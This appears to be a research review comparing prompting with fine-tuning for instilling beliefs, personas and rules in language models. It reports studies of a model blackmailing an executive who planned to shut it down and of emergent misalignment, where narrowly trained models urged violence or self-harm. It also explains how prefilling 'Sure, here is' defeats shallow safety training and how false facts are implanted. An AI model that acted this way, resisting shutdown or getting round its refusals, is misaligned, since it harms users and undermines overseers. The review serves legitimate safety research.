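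This alone doesn't show that the trained claims were shallow, because for most kinds of claim, the original model gave up real knowledge about as readily when a search returned a false account. If the standard is resemblance to what the model learned in its original training, the trained claims were roughly as resistant as they should be.

The implanted beliefs came up more often than ordinary knowledge does. One model, trained on a false account of the approval of a drug for ALS, a neurological disease, mentioned the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced the problem, as did starting every synthetic document with a marker, which taught the model to associate the topic with the marker. Trained models still raised their topics somewhat too often.

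Training a model on one false fact can also affect its judgement of unrelated things. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether 24 real things and 24 fictional or invented ones were real. They scored each model by the average probability it gave to the real things being real minus the average it gave to the others, so a perfect score was 1. The copies trained on a single fact lost much of the original model's ability to tell the two groups apart.

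### Personalities under pressure

A personality affects nearly every answer, so it might behave differently from a single false fact. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of giving a model one of 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving, poetic and deliberately harmful ones. The study used three small open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

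Their training method starts with about ten first-person statements describing the persona. A teacher model follows these statements while answering questions, and the smaller model learns to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. The smaller model then writes about its own character and holds conversations with itself. The researchers train it further on 10,000 of these reflections and 2,000 conversations.

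To test robustness, the researchers gave each model 500 prompts, then repeated them with each of eight instructions to drop the persona. In one, the model was asked to ignore any notion of role-play and answer in a way true to its "real identity". This produced 4,000 challenged answers for each combination of model, persona and method. The researchers then used a classifier to predict the persona from each answer and scored it with F1, which combines the share of a persona's examples that the classifier finds with the share of its labels for that persona that are correct. A perfect score is 1, while random guessing among 11 personas would score about 0.09.

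Personas set by system prompt were the most brittle, and the models often went back to sounding like a standard helpful assistant. Steering vectors held up much better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Fine-tuning had the highest average scores across the three models, and the full method did better than learning from the teacher alone.

In a second test, the original model answered a question in its usual style, then the trained model had to continue after the user wrote "Tell me more". This test shows that one fine-tune can be more robust than another, but it compared only two stages of fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how prompts would have done. The researchers also had another model judge whether the trained or prompted version gave more coherent answers.

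| Result | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 after learning from the teacher only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| F1 after the full method | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Trained answer judged more coherent than prompted answer | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |

Gemma's coherence result is too close to even to show a clear advantage, given its standard error of 6.2 percentage points. Maiya and colleagues noticed that Gemma exaggerated its prompted personas less than the other two models.

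The models' personas changed much more than their capabilities did. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama scored 67.4% originally and 65.3% with the loving persona, a difference within the margin of error. It scored 53.9% with the harmful persona, but that persona's instructions encouraged misleading answers. Qwen lost about seven points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with both the loving persona and one devoted to human flourishing.

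### How models lose hold of system prompts

A system prompt can also fail when users don't contradict it. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) added between one and 20 simple rules to the system prompt of a text adventure game. Each rule required the model to output certain text under a certain condition, and the user messages triggered the rules without contradicting them. The five models could follow a few rules fairly well, but their success rates approached zero as the number of rules rose to 20.

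These failures concern strength, not depth, because the models failed under ordinary conditions. They still matter when comparing prompting with fine-tuning. If the cake temperature is one of 20 instructions in a prompt, the model may miss it even if nobody argues against it. The system prompts that Mu and colleagues collected from two public platforms averaged about five rules.

They tested robustness more directly with 14 realistic system prompts. In one set of 239 handwritten messages, some fitted the prompt's rules and others conflicted with them. For example, one prompt told the model to write sales emails and not to engage with other topics, and a user asked it to email Apple's Tim Cook for help cancelling an Apple TV subscription. In another 504 tests, they filled the conversation with examples of an unrelated task to try to distract the model.

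| Model | Handwritten tests passed | Distraction tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.3% | 54.6% |
| o3-mini | 83.3% | 81.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.9% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as released | 47.3% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after further training | 66.9% | 81.0% |

The last two rows are for the same model, which followed the 14 test prompts better after the researchers trained it on examples of following other system prompts. DeepSeek R1's chat template placed the system message at the start without marking it as one, and Mu and colleagues took this as a sign that following it hadn't been a priority for the developer. A prompt that looks shallow on one model may therefore hold much better on another. These models all date from early 2025 or before, so the scores may understate how well current models follow system prompts.

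### Were the comparisons fair?

Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for fine-tuning but tried only 20 candidate prompts. They also developed their fine-tuning method on the Llama model used in most of the tests. But a longer prompt wouldn't necessarily have closed the gap. When they added 20 example exchanges, eight of which supported the false claim, prompting still did worse than fine-tuning, especially for egregious claims.

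Where the text appears may matter more than its length. In a comparison of ways to present a claim within the conversation, the system prompt had the weakest effect and a web page returned by a search tool had the strongest. The main comparison therefore used a well-written prompt in a weak position. A person who controls a downloaded model could put the false baking temperature in a search result instead, without changing any weights.

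The personality study may also have favoured training over prompting. Maiya and colleagues refined their persona descriptions using results from early trained models. If they reused those descriptions in the system prompts, the wording had been tuned for training, not prompting. Some of their challenges also asked the model to stop role-playing, which a prompted model could reasonably take as a request to drop its persona. The test showed that a user could cancel the prompted persona, but a deployer might have prevented this by adding an instruction to stay in character.

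Another scoring choice favours fine-tuning almost automatically. Sutradhar and Roger count an answer as a failure if it mentions the prompt as the source of a fact, because they want the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge. A trained model has no prompt to cite. In one experiment, 30% of the original model's answers went along with false facts, but only 8% did so without citing the prompt. If the prompted cake model writes "according to the information provided, bake at 450°F", it has used the false fact and cited its source. Whether that is shallow depends on whether the aim is to imitate knowledge or to produce the behaviour.

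None of these objections fully explains the gap in robustness. The gap appeared for both facts and personalities, in models from 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the extra prompts that Slocum and colleagues tried didn't remove it. But its size is uncertain, and it applies only to ordinary prompts on ordinary models, since developers can train a model to treat certain prompts as knowledge.

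It is also unclear whether the gap will grow or shrink as models improve. Slocum and colleagues found that larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, held trained claims at least as firmly as smaller ones, but they didn't report the same comparison for prompts. Sutradhar and Roger, whose largest model had 27 billion parameters, suspect that more capable models will be better at detecting conflicts between a fact in the prompt and their existing knowledge. If so, the prompted cake model would become harder to fool. Mu and colleagues found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini followed system prompts much more reliably than GPT-4o, which suggests a possible change in the other direction.

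## Where fine-tuning is shallow and prompting goes deep

When researchers argued against a model's false beliefs or told it to drop a persona, fine-tuned behaviour usually held up better than prompted behaviour. But some fine-tuning is shallow, including much of the training that makes models refuse dangerous requests, and some prompts change behaviour very widely. Researchers have also trained a model to keep to a fact in its prompt despite much of the arguing that would usually make it abandon that fact.

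### Refusals in the first few words

Developers fine-tune chat models to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi and colleagues, 2024) found that this training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, according to the summary in *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026).

This matters because the probability of a whole answer is a product of one probability per token. Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely just by changing how answers begin. The following invented figures show how:

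```
                                      before safety    after safety
                                      training         training
answer begins "Sure, here is"             0.90            0.001
harmful text follows that opening         0.80            0.75
harmful answer overall                    0.72            0.00075
```

The trained model now gives a harmful answer less than once in a thousand attempts. But if someone writes "Sure, here is" at the start of the answer and lets the model continue, the chance of harmful text rises to 75%. This trick, known as prefilling, requires no training, and anyone who runs a downloaded model can do it because they control the whole sequence of tokens. Rao and colleagues note that shallow safety training also explains why some models comply when an attacker adds certain text to the end of a request.

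Such a refusal usually holds under ordinary conditions but isn't robust, even though a developer trained it into the weights. The finding is two years old, and newer models may refuse in less superficial ways. Their refusals are still easy to remove by other means, as OpenAI did by fine-tuning gpt-oss, but that doesn't show whether the original refusals depended on the first few tokens.

### Emergent misalignment and its reversal

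In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave on unrelated topics. Betley and colleagues discovered this when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, and even with harmless data such as unpopular tastes in music.

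The same training data can affect one model greatly and another hardly at all. Domingues and colleagues trained adapters for eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They tested each model on eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and left out any test question on the same subject as the training data. Their score measures how far the rate of misbehaviour rose as a share of how far it could have risen:

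score = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 60% would therefore score 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Averaged over the datasets and behaviours, Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.306. Four Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models scored between 0.197 and 0.236, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.079, and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001. When the researchers trained the models on good answers to the same questions, the scores stayed near zero, so the effect came from the bad answers, not from fine-tuning itself.

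The extreme results need some caution. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on capability tests, so some of its apparent misbehaviour may be incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture that let the adapter change attention in only 16 of 64 layers, so a different kind of fine-tune might affect it more. The researchers trained each combination only once.

Rao and colleagues tested whether emergent misalignment survives further training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, using 6,000 questions that each had a risky and a safe answer. At regular points during training, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent and another model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment with human values.

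At first, the misalignment seemed very shallow. It rose sharply during the first round of risky advice, then fell steeply after only 40 examples of safe advice. The second round of risky advice did not bring it back, as though the safe advice had made the model immune.

However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. Neither the misalignment nor the recovery was permanent. They mostly studied one model and one dataset, although they saw similar trends with medical advice.

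The misalignment was also narrower than the results on the eight questions suggested. The fine-tuned models gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but Rao and colleagues saw no strong effect on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of openly harmful requests, so a test of refusals alone could have missed the change.

### Broad misbehaviour from a prompt

Afonin and colleagues (2026) reported that narrow examples in a prompt can also produce broad misalignment. If so, a model can generalise widely from narrow evidence without any change to its weights.

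In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning with two kinds of prompt on four open-weight models of 27 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code. They also prompted each original model, either with a system prompt telling it to be evil or with eight examples of evil answers and an unchanged system prompt. They tested all the versions on 2,000 real user messages, and GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 0 (harmless) to 100 (clearly evil).

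| Method | Average evil score | Average correlation with distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| Evil system prompt | 49.9 | −0.08 |
| Eight evil examples | 17.5 | +0.43 |

The last column shows whether a model misbehaved less on messages further from the training data. To measure distance, the researchers compared the original model's activations for each message with its average activations for the training data. A correlation of −1 would mean that evil scores always fell as distance grew. The correlation for fine-tuning is strongly negative, so the fine-tuned models behaved worst on messages that the original model represented much like the training data. This is how ordinary generalisation works, and it suggests that the models hadn't simply become evil.

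By this measure, the evil system prompt had a stronger effect than fine-tuning, and on average the effect didn't fade with distance. But the prompt told the model outright to be evil, while the code only implied it. The eight examples were also openly evil, and they answered the general questions that Betley and colleagues had used. They therefore don't test Afonin and colleagues' claim that a few narrow examples can have a wide effect.

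Li and colleagues conclude from the correlations that fine-tuning and prompting have fundamentally different effects, but the evidence for that is weaker. They apparently measured distance from the insecure code for all three methods. The prompted models were never given that code, so there is little reason to expect their behaviour to depend on distance from it. On one of the four models, Olmo 3.1 32B, the correlations for the system prompt and fine-tuning were also almost identical, at −0.66 and −0.65.

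### The same belief by training and by prompt

A fairer comparison would give a model the same belief by both routes. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with beliefs about the self. The study drew on Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a few core beliefs shape how people react to events, what they notice and whether they try. The six beliefs were that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each.

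For each belief, GPT-4o wrote about 340 short first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, that almost never named the belief. The researchers trained a separate adapter on each set of reactions for each of ten open-weight models, which ranged from 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They then tested the models with a questionnaire. Each item describes a situation and offers six replies, one for each belief. The main analysis covered 60 items on topics not covered in training, such as coping, memory and explanations of past events.

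Before training, the models chose the reply for a given belief 16.7% of the time on average, as expected with six options. Training on reactions that came from that belief raised the figure by 14 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model.

The beliefs also affected unrelated tasks. Models trained to react as if they were incapable answered "I don't know" to factual questions more often than models trained on the opposite belief. They still had the knowledge, because when the researchers removed that option, both groups got about the same number of questions right. On questions that both groups had answered correctly, the "incapable" models chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the others.

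This was not emergent misalignment. On free-form questions from Betley and colleagues, the models trained on these beliefs gave misaligned answers at most 0.1% of the time, compared with 8.9% to 17.4% for adapters known to cause emergent misalignment.

Wu and colleagues then put the beliefs in the prompt instead. They tried a one-sentence statement, a description of the persona, and that description plus 8 to 32 of the training examples. The most effective prompt shifted questionnaire answers by 7 to 21 points, depending on the model, compared with 14 to 24 points for training. Across four behavioural tasks and four models, prompting reproduced the effect of training in 14 of 16 cases. Both exceptions were competence-related tasks in Qwen3-8B, where only fine-tuning worked.

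The questionnaire results are less convincing for prompting than for fine-tuning. The persona description mentions some of the patterns the questionnaire measures, so a model could choose a reply because it resembles the description. When the researchers controlled for similarity of meaning, the prompt's effect on the specific belief dropped from 0.28 to 0.02 in their statistical model, while a clear effect of training remained. The behavioural tasks avoid most of this problem because a description of an incapable person doesn't contain answers to factual questions.

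The trained beliefs also depended on the prompt. During training, the system prompt told the model that it was an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. When the researchers removed that prompt or replaced it with a standard assistant prompt, the shift fell to between 44% and 88% of its original size. The study shows that a prompted belief can generalise widely, but the researchers didn't test whether either kind of belief holds up against contrary evidence or in long conversations.

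### An instruction to resist persuasion

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) gave six models yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, medicine and hate speech, then tried to talk them out of their correct answers over four turns. After each turn they asked the question again separately, so a model that politely objected but changed its answer would not pass.

They compared two defences, a system prompt telling the model to "maintain correct answers even when presented with persuasive arguments" and fine-tuning on 400 cases in which models had given way, to teach the model to recognise and resist persuasive tactics. They also repeated the test while asking each model how confident it was, which often made models easier to persuade. The table gives the percentage of questions on which persuasion did not turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

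| Model | No defence | Prompt | Fine-tuning | No defence, asked for confidence | Prompt, asked for confidence | Fine-tuning, asked for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 | 46.0 | 90.3 | 98.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 | 11.4 | 34.4 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 30.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 | 27.2 | 71.1 | 51.2 |
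| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 | 19.4 | 20.5 | 17.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 | 21.6 | 40.4 | 33.9 |

The prompt beat fine-tuning in seven of the 12 comparisons. The clearest case is Llama 3.3 70B, where one instruction tripled resistance to persuasion and fine-tuning barely changed it. The prompt also did better in both conditions on Qwen 2.5 7B, but only by 0.4 and 3.4 points. Fine-tuning did better in both conditions only on GPT-4o-mini, a hosted model that the researchers had to train through OpenAI's service.

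The measure overstates some models' resistance because it counts initially wrong answers as resistance. When asked for its confidence, the fine-tuned Mistral model initially answered only 79.1% of questions correctly. It kept about 38% of those correct answers, compared with the 51.2% in the table. Fine-tuning on many more than 400 examples might also have worked better.

Huang and colleagues told models to defend correct answers they had already given. Slocum and colleagues prompted models to defend claims that contradicted the models' own knowledge, and those models often dropped the false claims when challenged. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict. An ordinary prompt may be robust only when it agrees with what the model learned in training.

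### Training a model to believe its prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning normally takes a new training run for each set of false facts. Sutradhar and Roger tried to use a single run to make a model treat any fact in its prompt as its own knowledge, even when the fact contradicts what the model already knows.

The researchers generated up to 500 synthetic documents for each of about 1,000 false facts. They put each document's fact inside a special tag in the system prompt before the document, then trained Qwen3-8B to predict the documents but not the tagged facts. To predict the documents well, the model had to learn that whatever appeared in the tag was true in the text that followed. They also mixed in ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, so that the model would otherwise behave as before.

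The researchers tested the model by putting a new false fact in the tag. They had not trained the model on this fact and could change it by editing a sentence. Their main measure of belief was how often the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 other facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

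The prompted facts also became much more robust. In the test where a user objects twice, the original model stuck to the fact in 0.6% of conversations and the trained model in 47%. Models trained on a single fact in the usual way still did better on such tests.

Inside the network, the tag almost eliminated signs that the model registered a fact as false. Just after the tag, Sutradhar and Roger found this many words such as "false" among the Jacobian lens's top ten, on average:

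| Model | False fact in the tag | True fact in the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| After training on tagged facts | 0.013 | 0.010 |

They also compared false statements inside the tag with the same statements in a plain system prompt, using the same weights. For the trained models, the readings were at most 0.01 inside the tag and at least 0.31 outside it. So how deeply a prompt affects a model depends partly on the model's weights. After one person has done the fine-tuning, anyone who runs the model can change what it treats as true by writing a sentence inside the tag.

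The method has clear limits. On a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, belief rose to about 90% when the researchers counted every answer consistent with the fact, but stayed at or below 20% when they excluded answers that cited the prompt. The larger model was therefore mostly following the tag rather than treating the fact as its own knowledge. The smaller model also tended to cite the prompt for supposed events after its knowledge cutoff, since it had no earlier knowledge of them.

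The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag. Afterward, the model held to the fact despite a user's objections in 55% of conversations, up from 47%. But this reward was almost the same as their main measure of belief, so the model may partly have learned to hide where the fact came from.

The tag also worked less well for goals than for facts. Sutradhar and Roger tested the trained 27-billion-parameter model in a fictional office scenario where it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. A plain instruction changed this model's behavior more than a fact it had learned to believe. The model blackmailed the executive in 23 of 60 runs when an ordinary system prompt gave it the goal of putting business results before ethics, 14 of 60 when the goal was in the tag, and 11 of 60 when it had no goal.

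### Better predictors of depth

The way training data is presented can matter as much as its content. Rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, let Li and colleagues reduce the rate of emergent misalignment by 52.5% on average. Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same reactions presented in different ways. Its other answers shifted by 22.0 points when the reactions were framed as its own replies, 16.5 as the thoughts of someone called Sam and 11.2 as examples on a therapy worksheet.

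Variety also helps. Slocum and colleagues found this with documents about a single fact. Sutradhar and Roger found that training on more facts kept improving belief in new ones, but that using more than about 100 documents per fact helped little.

Slocum and colleagues found that claims contradicting basic knowledge were the hardest to implant, whether by prompt or by fine-tuning. Sutradhar and Roger had similar trouble even after training their model to believe the tag. When a user objected, the version that had also gone through reinforcement learning most often gave up the facts that produced the most internal signs of falsity.

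Model size is a weaker predictor. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and emergent misalignment. Wu and colleagues found that the smallest model shifted least and the largest most, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama came within a point of the 70-billion-parameter one. In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, Qwen 2.5 7B resisted persuasion better than the 72-billion-parameter version when neither had any defence, but the larger model gained much more from fine-tuning. Size may matter more for prompts that contradict a model's knowledge, if larger models are better at detecting the conflict, but most of the evidence for that comes from one 27-billion-parameter model.

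The effect of a prompt depends a lot on how the developer trained the model to read prompts. Mu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of following system prompts, which made it follow unfamiliar ones more reliably. Sutradhar and Roger did something similar for facts. A developer who trains a model this way also strengthens the prompts that other people write for it later.

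## When a prompt can be written into the weights

Someone whose system prompt works well may still want to remove it, because the model has to process it for every conversation and it takes up room that the user's text could fill. The insurer in the licensing example removed its prompt by training a second copy of its model on 50,000 answers generated with the prompt. In practice, a conversion like this is approximate, and how close it looks depends on the inputs used to test it.

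### Functional equivalence

A prompted model and a fine-tuned model are functionally equivalent if they give nearly the same output distribution over a stated set of inputs. Let D be a distribution of inputs, s the prompt, θ the original weights and θ′ the new ones. The two models are equivalent on D, to within ε, if

E over x from D of KL( p(y | s, x; θ) ‖ p(y | x; θ′) ) < ε

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a distribution Q is from a reference distribution P:

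KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) ), summed over all possible answers y

The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical, and large if Q rarely gives answers that P often gives. If the prompted model answers yes to some question 90% of the time and the fine-tuned model 80%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04. Unlike CAPA and the distance between capability profiles, this measure applies to free-form answers.

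A claim of equivalence means little unless it names both D and ε. Suppose D is a chatbot's real traffic, and one message in 1,000 is a jailbreak. The two models behave identically on everything else, but the prompted model complies with 1% of jailbreaks and the fine-tuned model with 90%. Counting each answer simply as complying or refusing gives:

```
KL on a jailbreak:     0.01 × ln(0.01/0.90) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.10) = 2.22
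KL on other messages:                                                0
average over D:        0.001 × 2.22                                = 0.0022
```

These models would count as equivalent at ε = 0.01, although almost every attack succeeds against one of them. If D contained only jailbreaks, the difference between them would be more than 200 times that threshold. Agreement on ordinary inputs is therefore no evidence that two models agree on adversarial ones.

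A small ε also doesn't rule out rare dangerous behaviour on ordinary inputs. If the fine-tuned model gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time, the prompted model never does, and they otherwise match, the divergence is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01. It is this small because the divergence averages over the prompted model's answers, so answers that only the fine-tuned model gives barely affect it.

It also matters whether ε applies to each token or to the whole answer, because an average of only 0.002 per token adds up to 0.6 over a 300-token answer.

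### Context distillation

The most direct way to write a prompt into the weights is to train a model to reduce this divergence. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) described this method, called context distillation. The researchers, at Anthropic, wanted models of up to 52 billion parameters to act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Their prompt contained 14 fictional conversations totalling 4,600 words, which probably filled most of the models' 8,192-token input. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway.

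In outline, context distillation works like this:

1. Make two copies of the model. The teacher has the prompt and keeps its weights fixed. The student starts with the same weights and has no prompt.
2. Collect inputs like those the student will receive. Nobody needs to write answers to them.
3. Run the teacher on each input and record the probability it gives to every possible next token at each step of the answer.
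4. Run the student on the same text without the prompt, and adjust its weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. After enough inputs, discard the teacher and the prompt.

The student's training loss is the divergence defined above, with the training inputs as D. Training therefore pushes the divergence down on those inputs and on any others the student treats as similar, but not elsewhere.

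The insurer used a cheaper version, which trains the student on the teacher's finished answers without recording the probabilities. On average this has the same target. If P is the teacher's distribution and Q the student's, the expected loss is

−E[ ln Q(y) ] = KL(P ‖ Q) + H(P), for answers y drawn from P

where H(P), the randomness in the teacher's own answers, doesn't depend on the student. But each finished answer carries less information. If the teacher would open with "Yes" 60% of the time and "Certainly" 40%, the recorded probabilities reveal this at once, while a single answer contains only one of the two.

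*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) reports a small-scale test of distillation using Qwen2.5-0.5B and six simple tasks, such as giving a country's capital, translating a word into French or doubling a number. With 16 examples in its prompt, the original model got 89.3% of test items right. A distilled version with no examples got 88.0% right and gave the same output as the prompted model on 82.9% of items. Its average divergence from the prompted model on the first token of the answer was 0.24, compared with 4.3 to 5.5 for the original model without examples.

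Those figures apply to test items in a single format: the word "Input", the item, then the word "Output". The researchers also tried five other wordings, including a plain equals sign after the item. The distilled model's accuracy fell to 20.5%, while the prompted model scored 79.9%. The comparison favours the prompt, because the researchers rewrote its examples to match each new wording. Still, testing only the original format would have made the two models look nearly interchangeable.

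### Training on the prompt's own text

Askell and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on the text of a prompt helped less than distillation. Training on a text makes the model more likely to write that text, but doesn't directly teach it to do what the text asks. For example, training on the prompt "Always answer in French" raises the probability of those four English words, but gives the model no examples of French answers.

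Askell and colleagues suggest that, for very small datasets, a prompt works as a prior, while fine-tuning changes the distribution of data the model predicts. Fourteen conversations in a prompt can show a model what kind of assistant to be. Training it on only those conversations may also bias it toward their particular topics and phrases.

The same difference appears when a model is given new facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a hosted Google model, the same invented facts either in its prompt or as training data. In one dataset, about fictional celebrities, the model might learn that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*, and then have to pick the film's director from four names. It almost always succeeded with the dataset in its prompt but almost always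 failed after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model did much worse than guessing because it preferred names that had followed a description in its training data.

The gap was smaller for reversed comparisons between made-up creatures, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and large for syllogisms, in which the model had to combine two statements from the training data. In a bigger dataset covering 110 linked categories, with nonsense words in place of real ones, the fine-tuned model got some reversals right. Lampinen and colleagues think that related facts may have given it another way to reach the answer. Neither method did well on categories for which the data contained only one fact.

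Lampinen and colleagues largely closed the gap by changing the training data. They had a model read the data in its prompt and write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, then fine-tuned on these as well. In many cases this beat prompting. The method resembles context distillation, since the model trains on conclusions it would draw from the text as well as the text itself. Training on such inferences may also explain why Slocum and colleagues' fine-tuned models generalised about as well as prompted ones, since their 40,000 varied documents spelled out many consequences of each false claim.

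Another approach prepares the model in advance, so that training on a text has the same effect as putting it in the prompt. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) tried this with Llama 3.2 1B in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, using two nested training loops. The inner loop takes a single training step on a passage. The outer loop adjusts the starting weights so that, after this step, the model answers questions as the original model would with the passage in its prompt.

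The results below come from a variant that used correct answers as the target. The researchers found that it performed almost the same as the original method. Each figure is the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Passage in the prompt | One step, ordinary weights | One step, prepared weights | One step on a prepared adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD: questions about a passage | 87.7 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 72.0 |
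| WikiText: continuing an article | 43.0 | 29.1 | 37.2 | 38.3 |

Preparation closed 28% of the gap between a training step and a prompt on SQuAD, and 58% on WikiText. Preparing a LoRA adapter and applying the training step only to it raised the figures to 61% and 66%. Zhang and colleagues suspect the adapter did better because restricting the change prevented overfitting.

The skill also transferred poorly to new conditions. Preparation on WikiText barely helped on SQuAD, where accuracy rose from 47.3% to 48.0% at best. When the model had to absorb 16 passages in one step, a version prepared on single passages scored 39.6%, compared with 42.6% for the unprepared model and 46.6% for a version prepared on groups of 16. The researchers had little computing power and used a small model, so longer preparation on more varied text might work better.

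### An exact update for one input

Distillation approximates a prompt's effect by trial and correction. Dherin and colleagues prove an exact formula for that effect, but only for one token in one block of the network.

Each block has an attention layer, which gathers information from the tokens so far into a vector, followed by a feed-forward network, which starts by multiplying that vector by a weight matrix W. In a simplified block, the prompt can affect the feed-forward network only by changing the vector it receives. Let A(x) be that vector without the prompt, A(C, x) the vector with the prompt C, and ΔA = A(C, x) − A(x) the difference. The aim is a change ΔW that has the same effect without the prompt:

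(W + ΔW) A(x) = W A(C, x)

Replacing A(C, x) with A(x) + ΔA and cancelling W A(x) from both sides leaves

ΔW A(x) = W ΔA

One solution is

ΔW = (W ΔA) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

The formula can be checked by multiplying both sides by A(x). On the right-hand side, A(x)ᵀ A(x) equals ‖A(x)‖², which cancels the denominator and leaves W ΔA. The formula works whenever A(x) is not zero. Other matrices would also satisfy the equation, but Dherin and colleagues prove that this one has the smallest sum of squared entries. It is a column times a row, so it has rank 1, the lowest rank a LoRA adapter can have.

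Here is the calculation with vectors of length two:

```
W = [[1, 2], [0, 1]]      A(x) = (1, 1)      A(C, x) = (2, 1)

with the prompt:      W A(C, x) = (1×2 + 2×1, 0×2 + 1×1)        = (4, 1)

change in the vector: ΔA   = (2, 1) − (1, 1)                    = (1, 0)
                      W ΔA                                      = (1, 0)
change in weights:    ΔW   = (1, 0)(1, 1)ᵀ / 2                  = [[0.5, 0.5], [0, 0]]

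without the prompt:   (W + ΔW) A(x) = [[1.5, 2.5], [0, 1]] (1, 1) = (4, 1)
```

With the same prompt, the patched weights fail on an input whose vector is (1, 0) without the prompt and (1, 1) with it. The prompted model computes W(1, 1) = (3, 1), but the patched model computes (1.5, 0), which is wrong in both entries. The formula contains A(x), so each input needs its own patch.

Real blocks also have a shortcut that carries the attention vector around the feed-forward network. Correcting for it requires a second change, which adds ΔA to a bias and works like a steering vector. Dherin and colleagues made both corrections at every layer of a ten-layer model and found that the outputs with and without the prompt differed by only about a millionth. But computing the corrections requires running the model with the prompt, so this method alone can't eliminate the need for the prompt.

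### One update for many inputs

A single patch, [[2, −1], [1, −1]], reproduces the prompt's effect exactly for both inputs in the example. A 2×2 matrix can fit two inputs that point in different directions, but it generally fails on a third.

Suppose the vector for a third input is (0, 1) without the prompt and (0, 2) with it. A fixed patch M now has to produce these values of W ΔA:

```
input without prompt    M must add    best fixed M adds    error
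(1, 1)                  (1, 0)        (2, 2/3)             ( 1,  2/3)
(1, 0)                  (2, 1)        (1, 1/3)             (−1, −2/3)
(0, 1)                  (2, 1)        (1, 1/3)             (−1, −2/3)
```

No matrix can satisfy all three rows. Since (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), any fixed matrix that adds (2, 1) for each of those must add (4, 2) for (1, 1), but the prompt requires (1, 0). The least-squares fit is M = [[1, 1], [1/3, 1/3]], which gets every input somewhat wrong. Vectors in real models have hundreds or thousands of entries, so a fixed patch can fit many more inputs, but a deployed model processes far more tokens than its vectors have entries.

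Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, built a practical method from this compromise. They run the model on sample inputs with and without the prompt. At each layer, they add the average ΔA to a bias and compute one weight change for all the samples:

ΔW = ( Σ W ΔAᵢ aᵢᵀ ) ( Σ aᵢ aᵢᵀ )⁻¹

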